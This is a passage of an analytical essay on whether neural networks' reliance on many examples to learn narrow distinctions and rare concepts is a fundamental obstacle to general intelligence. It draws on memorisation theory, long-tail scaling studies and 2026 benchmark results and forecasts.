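The limit comes from ties, so a system that can grade similarity precisely avoids it. Suppose the score is e^(−μd), where d is the distance from the probe and μ sets how fast similarity falls. With items at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 and μ = 100, the system picks the closer one 99.995% of the time. As μ grows, both tasks approach perfect scores. But the closer item's score is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so adding one millionth to both scores would lower that 99.995% to almost exactly 50%. Nurisso and colleagues argue that virtually any loss of precision restores the trade-off.

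The rule for choosing also matters, because ordinary classifiers pick the category with the highest score instead of choosing in proportion to the scores. If similarity declines steadily with distance, nothing scores as high as the item itself, so a system that picks the highest score would make no identification errors. It would also get the similarity task right whenever at least one item was in range, which gives p_S = 1 − (1 − b)²/2. Widening the range would then improve similarity judgements without causing identification errors. Noise would bring back some of the trade-off, but how much depends on the network and can't be calculated from the formulas for proportional choice.

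Extra dimensions help too. When Nurisso and colleagues gave their tiny network more than 10 internal numbers, its representations interfered less and identification improved. They also calculated the trade-off for input spaces with one to eight dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the curve moved towards better identification, while the best similarity scores stayed about the same. Representations in large networks usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. BioCLIP 2 seems to use these extra dimensions, since it represents age and species in increasingly separate directions.

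The theory also covers only a single comparison with a single similarity score, and only representations that aren't built from simpler parts. A birdwatcher can compare two warblers' wing bars, then eye stripes, then songs, using a different notion of similarity each time. The question about birth years can also be answered in steps. If Alice was born in 1650 and Bob in 1690, finding out who was born closer to 1890 takes two subtractions, and the answer doesn't depend on how similar the years seem. The researchers told the models to reply with only a name, so the models couldn't write out the subtractions. They didn't test models that could write them out or use a calculator.

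Checking step by step also has limits. If an image encoder has given two warblers identical vectors, reasoning about those vectors cannot tell the birds apart. The system would need to process the photograph again, perhaps enlarged around the head.

The theory therefore supports a limit on doing both tasks at once with one coarse measure of similarity. In the theory, identification becomes perfect as b approaches zero, so it doesn't support the claim that networks can't draw narrow distinctions.

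### Why rare cases need examples of their own

A shortage of examples could explain many of the same errors without any fixed limit. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different bird species photographed close up or in foliage. A few subpopulations are common, but many others appear only once or twice in the training data. The theory assumes that a network can't reliably classify a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example of it. If the network has seen only one, and nothing else in the data indicates the right label, it can learn from that example only by memorising it.

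Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs. Common kinds of bird account for 80% of all photographs. Another 10% come from 100 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the last 10% from 100,000 oddities, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, about 37 of the uncommon kinds and 100 of the oddities appear exactly once in training.

Memorising the 37 photographs of uncommon kinds can add up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, because each of those kinds makes up 0.1% of new photographs. Memorising the 100 oddities adds about 0.01 points. But each of these 137 photographs is the only one of its kind in the training set, so the network has no way to separate the useful ones from the oddities and has to memorise them all to get the benefit. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) makes the same point about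 examples too rare to matter.

Memorising doesn't help with kinds that never appear in training. In this example, about 37 of the uncommon kinds are missing. More data covers rarer kinds, but not all of them. With 10,000 photographs, practically all of the uncommon kinds would appear, but 99% of the oddities would still be missing.

Feldman proves a general version of this:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (number of once-seen examples that the network gets wrong)

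where τ is roughly the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. The cost can be substantial. Take 50,000 photographs from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the photographs will be the only one of their kind. With ten classes, a network that doesn't fit these photographs loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, while even the best possible learner makes about 15% errors.

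To look for this effect in practice, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on random samples of 70% of ImageNet. They could then compare networks that had seen a particular photograph with networks that hadn't:

memorisation = P(right on the photograph, if trained on it) − P(right, if not trained on it)

About 32% of the training photographs scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The researchers also found 1,462 test photographs for which at least one memorised training photograph raised accuracy by at least 15 points. For 1,298 of these, only one did. The paired training and test photographs usually looked alike.

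These test photographs make up only 2.9% of the test set, so dependence on single examples is modest on ImageNet, where every category has many photographs. The theory also overstates how much a network needs a separate example of every kind. In the BREEDS tests, networks did far better than chance at classifying subclasses that were absent from their training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) makes the related criticism that an information-theoretic version of the argument assumes extreme data, in which examples that appear only once play a central role.

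### How accuracy grows with frequency

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how the accuracy of CLIP models depends on how often a concept appears in their training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and searched the training data for pairs where the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging network also found it in the picture. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

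accuracy ≈ c + k × log₁₀(count)

Each further gain of k points therefore takes ten times as many examples. The table shows average accuracy for one network design trained on three datasets.

| Training pairs | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| 12 million | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| 400 million | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

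The trend remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and when they used networks trained only on synthetic images. They conclude that models like CLIP don't really generalise to concepts they haven't seen, and need exponentially more data for steady gains.

The table gives reasons to doubt the stronger half of that conclusion. With 1 to 10 examples of a concept, accuracy is 12% for the network trained on 3 million pairs and 52% for the one trained on 400 million. Some of this difference probably comes from missed examples, since the search was imperfect and a larger dataset contains more examples to miss. The concepts in each column also differ between datasets. But a network that has seen many other birds may well need fewer examples of a new one. Accuracy also rises more slowly in the largest dataset, by about 6 points for each tenfold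 increase in examples, compared with about 10 in the middle one.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and ran 40 models on it. Among models trained on the same two billion pairs, the smallest scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare concepts, and the largest scored 80.1% and 63.5%. The gap shrank from 25 points to 17 without any new data. A model trained on a more carefully filtered dataset scored 71.9% on the rare concepts, with a gap of under 12 points. Many of the rare concepts are hard to tell apart from their relatives, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

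Language models show a similar pattern with facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model they tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

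To test whether rare facts are simply harder, the researchers deleted all the relevant documents for some questions and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that accuracy depends on the documents themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the trend across model sizes and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times the size of the largest model in the trend, which had 176 billion parameters, and the estimate assumes that nothing else about training improves. It is better evidence that scaling up the models of 2022 was an inefficient way to teach them rare facts than that large models can't learn such facts.

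### Do networks need more examples than people?

None of these experiments compares how much people and networks learn from the same examples. Kandpal and colleagues report that human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the people could read a relevant text while answering, so the comparison measures reading rather than how many examples people need. Language models given the same kind of text also did best on those questions.

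The dog-breed comparison by Shankar and colleagues is also hard to interpret. Networks usually train on about 1,300 photographs per category, far more than the people in the comparison could consult. But those people had spent decades looking at animals, and the network may have needed its extra photographs to learn what any adult already knows about legs, fur and shadows. A network pretrained on millions of other pictures has something closer to that experience, and it often does well with only a few labelled examples. BioCLIP 2 did so in five-example tests, though it had already seen many of the species.

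The exponential trend doesn't settle the matter either, because it is based on counts of noisy web captions used to train networks from scratch. A network could learn far more from ten clear, correctly named photographs than from ten such captions. Networks may well need many more examples than people do, but the number of captions is a poor estimate of how many more.

### More data or a better mixture

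There is more direct evidence that current datasets lack the examples. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) trained the same networks on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs. Each training run processed 100 billion pairs in total, repeating the smaller datasets. The table shows the largest network's error rates in percent.

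| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no labelled examples | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| ImageNet, ten examples per class | 32.4 | 29.8 | 29.3 |
| Bird species, ten examples per class | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Cars, ten examples per class | 11.3 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Where a household photograph was taken, ten examples per place | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

The last tenfold increase in data hardly helped on ImageNet, but it reduced the error on birds by 2.8 points, slightly more than the increase before it. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed this gain. The researchers also estimated how low the error on birds would go with unlimited training on each dataset, and the estimate fell from 40.6% to 37.4% to 33.9% as the data grew. Not every test improved, and an error of 36% is still high, but these results are what we would expect if rare categories had too few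 examples.

Collecting more data of every kind is an inefficient way to get examples of rare things. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment with a small vision-language model and photographs from a collection covering 366,600 species. The researchers trained the model on three data mixtures, for 12 billion tokens each, and tested its accuracy on common and rare species.

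| Training mixture | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|
| 46 million photographs at random | 78.9 | 10.5 |
| 46 million, at most 1,000 per species | 79.2 | 44.9 |
| 15 million, at most 100 per species, three passes | 60.3 | 89.4 |

Capping common species at 1,000 photographs quadrupled accuracy on rare species without reducing accuracy on common ones. The tighter cap doubled accuracy on rare species again, but accuracy on common species fell by 19 points. For a species with fewer than 100 photographs, both capped mixtures presumably contain the same pictures, but the one with the tighter cap shows each of them three times. Much of the original failure was therefore due to how rarely the model saw the pictures, rather than to a shortage of them. Similarly, the equations of Saxe and colleagues predict that a network takes longer to learn distinctions within a rare category. ByteDance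 Seed describes the final gain as memorisation, so it may not all carry over to very different photographs of the same species.

Choosing the mixture more carefully can avoid the loss on common categories. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) tested a method that shows rare concepts to a CLIP-style network more often. The network did better on rare ImageNet categories than one trained the standard way on twice as many samples, and lost almost nothing on common ones.

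For language, *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small models on words that are rare in their training text. The models scored much lower on these words than on common ones. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised their scores on rare words without any increase in model size.

Synthetic data may not fill the remaining holes in training data, because image generators learn from the same uneven web data. Udandarao and colleagues used three generators to produce images of common and rare concepts, then searched a collection of real photographs for the best match to each image. The match showed the right concept 8 to 13 percentage points less often for the rare ones. A CLIP model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs scored 9.2% on their test of rare concepts, slightly less than one trained on 12 million real pairs. Both results come from generators that are now old.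 Better ones may produce more accurate pictures, but if a generator has never learned what a wormsnake looks like, its pictures can't be used to train another network to recognise one.

Some rare inputs don't need examples of their own, because they are new combinations of familiar parts. A thousand kinds of object can form almost 500,000 different pairs, and no dataset covers them all evenly. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the separate frequencies of two objects in CLIP's training data accurately predict how well it handles them together, so it can handle a rare pair if both objects are common enough. This helps less with telling apart two warblers that differ in a single marking, unless the network has learned that marking as a separate part.

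### Looking things up

A system doesn't have to learn every rare category in advance if it can look up the ones it needs. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by adding three Wikipedia paragraphs, found by an automatic search, to each question. Accuracy improved for questions of every frequency, but most for the rare ones, where it was no longer much lower than for the rest. They conclude that looking up rare facts is a more promising way to handle them than building larger models.

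Models can also learn from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *LongTail-Swap* found signs of it in models trained on 100 million words or fewer, so it isn't confined to very large models. The paper suggests using it to improve performance on rare words.

The same approach should work for images, with a field guide in place of Wikipedia. Udandarao and colleagues propose giving models a description of a rare concept along with its name. However, the search that Kandpal and colleagues used was somewhat less reliable for rare subjects. A system given a photograph without a name also has to work out what to search for, and once it finds the right page, it still has to detect the eye stripe that the page describes.

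## Does the gap stand in the way of general intelligence?

Looking things up helps with rare categories that someone has already described. The argument for a fundamental obstacle is about distinctions that are new to the system, and it needs three premises:

- Networks learn a narrow distinction only from examples that cover it densely.
- A general intelligence must draw new narrow distinctions from a few examples.
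- No extension of current methods will give networks that ability.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form. Each of the three premises has defenders, but few people hold all three, and most defenders discuss generalisation as a whole rather than close categories such as warbler species or dog breeds. Their arguments apply to close categories only if telling them apart is like solving other unfamiliar problems.

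### Do networks need dense examples?

In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, described a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that turns one set of points, such as photographs, into another, such as labels. He argued that training can find the right transformation only if a smooth one exists and the examples cover the space densely. In his example, a network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in a few attempts. Chollet called the network's ability "local generalization" and the human one "extreme generalization".

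Much of the evidence on narrow categories is consistent with this account, including the drop in accuracy on unseen kinds in the BREEDS tests. But the number of examples a network needs isn't fixed, since CLIP models did better on rare concepts when they had trained on more examples of other concepts.

Large models can also learn some new rules from very few examples. Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 test typically gives two to six examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). The system must apply the rule to a new grid. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on this test and its successor in July 2026. The grids are small and use only ten colours, so they involve none of the changes in pose and lighting that make birds hard to identify. Although a high score is good evidence that a model can learn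 a new rule from a handful of examples, it is weak evidence that the model could learn to distinguish two similar warblers that way.

A subtler version of the premise is that models can recombine what they know but can't go beyond it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, Abram found language models reliable on textbook questions about category theory, a branch of mathematics, but they made basic mistakes when a question departed from the usual examples. One explanation Abram considered is that models are good at interpolating between examples but bad at extrapolating from them. A curve fitted to data has the same weakness, since it can go almost anywhere beyond the last data point.

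This explanation depends on where a language model's data ends, which nobody can say. If every recombination of everything ever written counts as interpolation, so does nearly any task, and people can attribute a failure to a task being outside the data only after the model has failed. To support the premise, the explanation would have to predict which new distinctions a model will fail to learn.

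### How much data do people need?

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs SSI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first.

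Patel put numbers on the difference in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*.

| Skill | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of everyday experience | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting those 16 years |
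| Controlling a robot arm remotely | A few hours | Millions of hours of demonstrations, still too few for complex, open-ended tasks |

A language model trains on about 50,000 times as much language as a person encounters if it sees 10 trillion tokens, and a million times as much if it sees 200 trillion. Patel estimates that counting all the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio by a factor of a hundred or more. But Patel argues that the extra sensory data can't be what makes people smart, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent in general. This is a good argument about general intelligence, but it is weaker for telling birds apart by sight, where visual experience presumably matters a great deal.

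Another objection is that evolution did most of the training. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to store what a large model learns, estimating the genome at 3 gigabytes and a leading model at terabytes. The genome's three billion letters actually take up less than one gigabyte at two bits each, which strengthens the point. Evolution could still have supplied something more compact, such as good learning rules.

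Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of the human advantage in vision, hearing and movement. He thinks it can't explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, because these skills are too recent. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. His argument is less relevant to telling apart warblers or dog breeds, because these tasks rely on vision, where he thinks evolution may have helped.

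A third objection is that larger models learn more from each example, so models might catch up by growing. Patel tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the training of language models in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. If a developer splits a fixed computing budget between N and D in the best way, the formula implies that

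α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the first term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size before the loss returned to its old level. The amount of data needed would therefore fall by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel gives the figure as roughly 10. Either way, it is tiny beside a gap of thousands or millions.

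This is a strong argument against relying on size alone, but the formula describes one way of training and can't rule out better ones. Abram points to the BabyLM Challenge, where researchers train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. By adjusting the design and going over the text many times, they produced models that matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. This shows that the need for enormous datasets depends partly on the training method. But GPT-2 is far less capable than an educated adult, so the result doesn't show that models can learn as efficiently as people do.

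These totals are also a poor guide to how many examples a trained system needs to learn its next distinction. Patel argues that models still need a great deal of data for each new skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write sample solutions and marking schemes. A model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

### Must a general intelligence learn new distinctions quickly?

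The answer depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This makes the second premise nearly true by definition wherever people learn from a few examples. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard is easier to meet in this respect because it leaves out specialist knowledge.

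Sutskever rejects the idea of a finished system that can already do every job. He points out that people don't meet that standard either, since they have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they need it. He pictures superintelligence as more like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, fast learning matters more and knowing the names of warblers matters less.

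But people don't learn every narrow distinction quickly. The researchers who practised naming ImageNet categories for about two months still did worse than a network on dogs. Birdwatchers and radiologists train for years. If general intelligence required learning such distinctions from a handful of examples, most people would lack it too. A fairer version of the premise would require a system to learn them with about as much time and data as a person needs. The comparisons of total training data suggest that current models don't meet even this requirement in many fields, but they don't measure how much data models need for close categories.

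A system may also be able to get around the problem by looking up a description, measuring a wing or a leaf, or training a specialist network. Cognizant's researchers trained a model with only 75 million parameters on ARC data and had its answers to the first ARC test after a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the puzzles. But the researchers had designed it around the grids, and it scored only about 17% on the second ARC test, so this is not a general solution. Language models can now do some of this engineering themselves. Alberto writes that, according to OpenAI, the largest version of GPT-5.6 carried out the later training of a smaller version without human help. A system like that could presumably train a bird classifier if someone had photographs to train it on, but nobody has enough images of a newly discovered disease with six known patients.

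Naming species and reasoning are different skills, so a weakness in one doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. A model that confuses two warblers may still be able to prove theorems or draft contracts. But the weakness does affect reasoning that starts from what the model sees. A medical system that misreads a scan can choose the wrong treatment even if its reasoning is sound.

Tsvi offers a deeper reason to think that fast learning matters. Tsvi argues that children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and later attach the word to it, whereas language models take their concepts from people. On this account, general intelligence requires the ability to form concepts for oneself, because someone has to form a concept before anyone can name it. Learning to tell apart two warblers that ornithologists have already named is therefore easier than noticing that what everyone calls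 one species is really two.

A stronger form of this objection distinguishes a cluster of similar images from a concept. A network may group all pictures of men together without being able to use "man" in a general statement such as "all men are mortal". The statement has to remain true when the pictures change, and similarity between images doesn't guarantee that. This was a reasonable worry about the image classifiers of the 2010s, but it is much harder to defend for systems that write computer-checked proofs, because those proofs are full of statements about every object of some kind.

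### Can current methods supply the ability?

Chollet's 2017 essay also states the third premise clearly, and nine years of progress have tested it. He wrote that programming, long-term planning and applying the scientific method were out of reach for deep learning, however much data people used. For example, he argued that nobody could train a network to read a product description and generate the code, even with millions of descriptions and matching programs.

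This prediction was wrong. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, built and deployed web applications from prompts. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that by August its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but its estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning and scientific work are out of reach.

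A network can sort a list without becoming a sorting program. It can write one and run it, and the program will sort any list exactly, however smooth the network's own layers are. Chollet argued that most programs can't take the form of a smooth transformation, which may be true, but it doesn't prevent a network from writing them. He was partly right about what networks lacked, since he suggested that programs would be a good medium for abstract reasoning, but wrong that training on more data couldn't teach networks to write programs.

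Chollet's later remarks are less specific. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his older comment that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because the industry had concentrated on language models. This claim of a delay doesn't imply that AGI is impossible.

Sublime (2024) argues more broadly in *The AI Race* that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI because they need too much data, have fixed inputs and outputs, learn only from objectives that suit gradient descent, and can't learn symbolic rules.

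Developers of vision-language models routinely add image inputs to an already trained language model. This makes Sublime's claim that anyone who changes a network's inputs must retrain it from scratch out of date.

Sublime also argues that repeated rounds of training must eventually stop helping. He defines a measure of how far a trained system's abilities extend beyond its examples, and assumes that it falls to zero as the number of examples grows. But this measure would also fall to zero for a perfect learner, because once the examples cover every problem, there is nothing left to generalise to. The assumption therefore doesn't show that a system must stop short of human ability.

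Other critics now think that models have begun to use symbols. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says that Astra vindicates this view because it explicitly builds such models during some of its most impressive work. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

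Sutskever doesn't hold the third premise. He doubts that making models a hundred times larger would transform them, but he thinks there is probably a way to make them generalise like people, since people prove it is possible. His one reservation is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the problem harder.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most tests to measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Players get simple turn-based games without instructions and have to work out from experience what the goal is, which objects matter and what each action does. People can solve all the games. The table shows models' 2026 scores in percent, also taken from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

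| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The first and last rows are only about five months apart. Some of the early failure also had little to do with learning. The standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material, its score rose almost fivefold. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all users and were not developed for the test.

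With OpenAI's settings, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The average reduction was 51.7%, according to Live Science. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation it devised and used them to plan. In these games, a current system learns new distinctions, such as which block moves which bar, from less experience than people need.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The comparison leaves out everything Astra learned before the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The games are closed and fully predictable, and ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

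The pictures are simple too, so the test gives little evidence of how well a system distinguishes things that look alike. Ordinary video games have much richer scenes. In late November, almost three months after Astra's results, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still listed how quickly people master a new video game as one of the main differences between them and current AI.

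### The Riemann hypothesis and freelance work

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

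The length of the proof makes it very strong evidence that a system built on current methods can keep closely related meanings apart. Before these results, Abram had complained that models' attempts at new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. A computer check removes the worry that this proof contains such an error.

The result is much weaker evidence about learning new distinctions from a few examples. Claude had trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read, and a checker lets it make repeated attempts. A proof may introduce useful concepts, but Bernhard Riemann posed the question and Alpöge guided the approach. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a famous problem anyway. This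 counts against the view that such problems require those abilities, but it doesn't show that AI has them.

The proof also provides no evidence about vision. More generally, success in mathematics has been a poor predictor of success elsewhere. In *AI and the future of math*, Patel recalls asking the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson three years earlier whether a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would amount to AGI. Sanderson predicted that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right.

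The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is difficult to explain if these projects depend on an ability that current methods can't produce. Freelance briefs also contain distinctions particular to one client, such as between the style the client wants and a similar one. Still, the total score doesn't separate the reasons a project succeeds or fails. An agent might fail because it can't tell two styles apart, or because it loses track of a large file. Some kinds of project are also common enough that developers could train for them directly.

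GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but about 21% on freelance work, according to Anthropic's results. Evidently, a model can learn the rules of unfamiliar games faster than people do and still be unable to do most freelance work. It may fail because it misses fine distinctions in rich material, because the tasks are long and complicated, or for some other reason, and we can't tell which from either score.

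### Fundamental obstacle, cause of delay or no obstacle?

If the gap is a fundamental obstacle, people will always stay ahead of neural networks, even with more data, larger models and better versions of current training. Chollet in 2017 and Sublime in 2024 came closest to saying this about generalisation. Tsvi makes the weaker claim that a strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn, that evolution found these through a very long search, and that researchers have few of them. This could make AGI slow to arrive, but researchers could still find the missing ideas.

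If the gap causes delay, models can learn each new field, but only after someone has collected enough examples. Patel defended a version of this view in June 2026. Very inefficient training can still be profitable, because a model can learn a skill once and use it in billions of conversations. Nobody would train a human programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming competent, because that person could then work on only one project at a time. The need for examples remains a problem in jobs where people regularly face situations that nobody could have prepared examples of.

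By 13 November, Patel expected a shorter delay. Earlier in the year, Patel would have guessed that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change, because AI research, like mathematics, has many goals that a computer can score, such as how well a model predicts unseen text.

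Patel still believes in the gap. In the later discussion, Patel says that models lack basic human learning abilities, are worse than people at almost everything, and can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit a video podcast. Patel now claims that models can improve AI research without those abilities, and that the improved research will then supply them. Abram had made a similar argument to Tsvi, that models can keep some basic weaknesses as long as the abilities needed for AI research continue to improve.

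A weak point in this argument is that AI researchers, human or artificial, might improve every score without improving the ability to learn new distinctions quickly. Cindy Wu, one of the people whose objections Patel answers, says that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat, and this ability may be one of those vague goals. Patel replies that good measures exist, including how fast a system masters an unseen video game. Patel also cites research with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering data and producing synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. These methods may work less well for rare diseases or new species, where the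 missing data has to be collected from the world.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more confident. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away" once AI speeds up AI research. He thinks there is over a 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone, without much more computing power or real-world data, can keep accelerating research.

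Other forecasts from November 2026 are also far apart. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Zvi Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of superintelligence that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, in Don’t Worry About the Vase's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises arguments by Ramez Naam, and by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each advance in AI is getting more expensive. Even these sceptics argue from costs and diminishing returns, not from any difficulty with close categories.

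Finally, the gap would be no obstacle if AGI didn't require closing it, or if AGI had already arrived. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang think it has, but Marcus disagrees. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports his estimate that Astra meets one or two of the ten criteria for AGI he proposed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Other people need not accept those criteria.

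Testing Erdil's forecasts for 2027 would provide better evidence about how networks handle new narrow distinctions than another proof would. Although he expects full automation to come late, he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online video game shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both tasks involve unfamiliar scenes full of things that look alike, and developers can't collect examples of every game or every shirt in advance.
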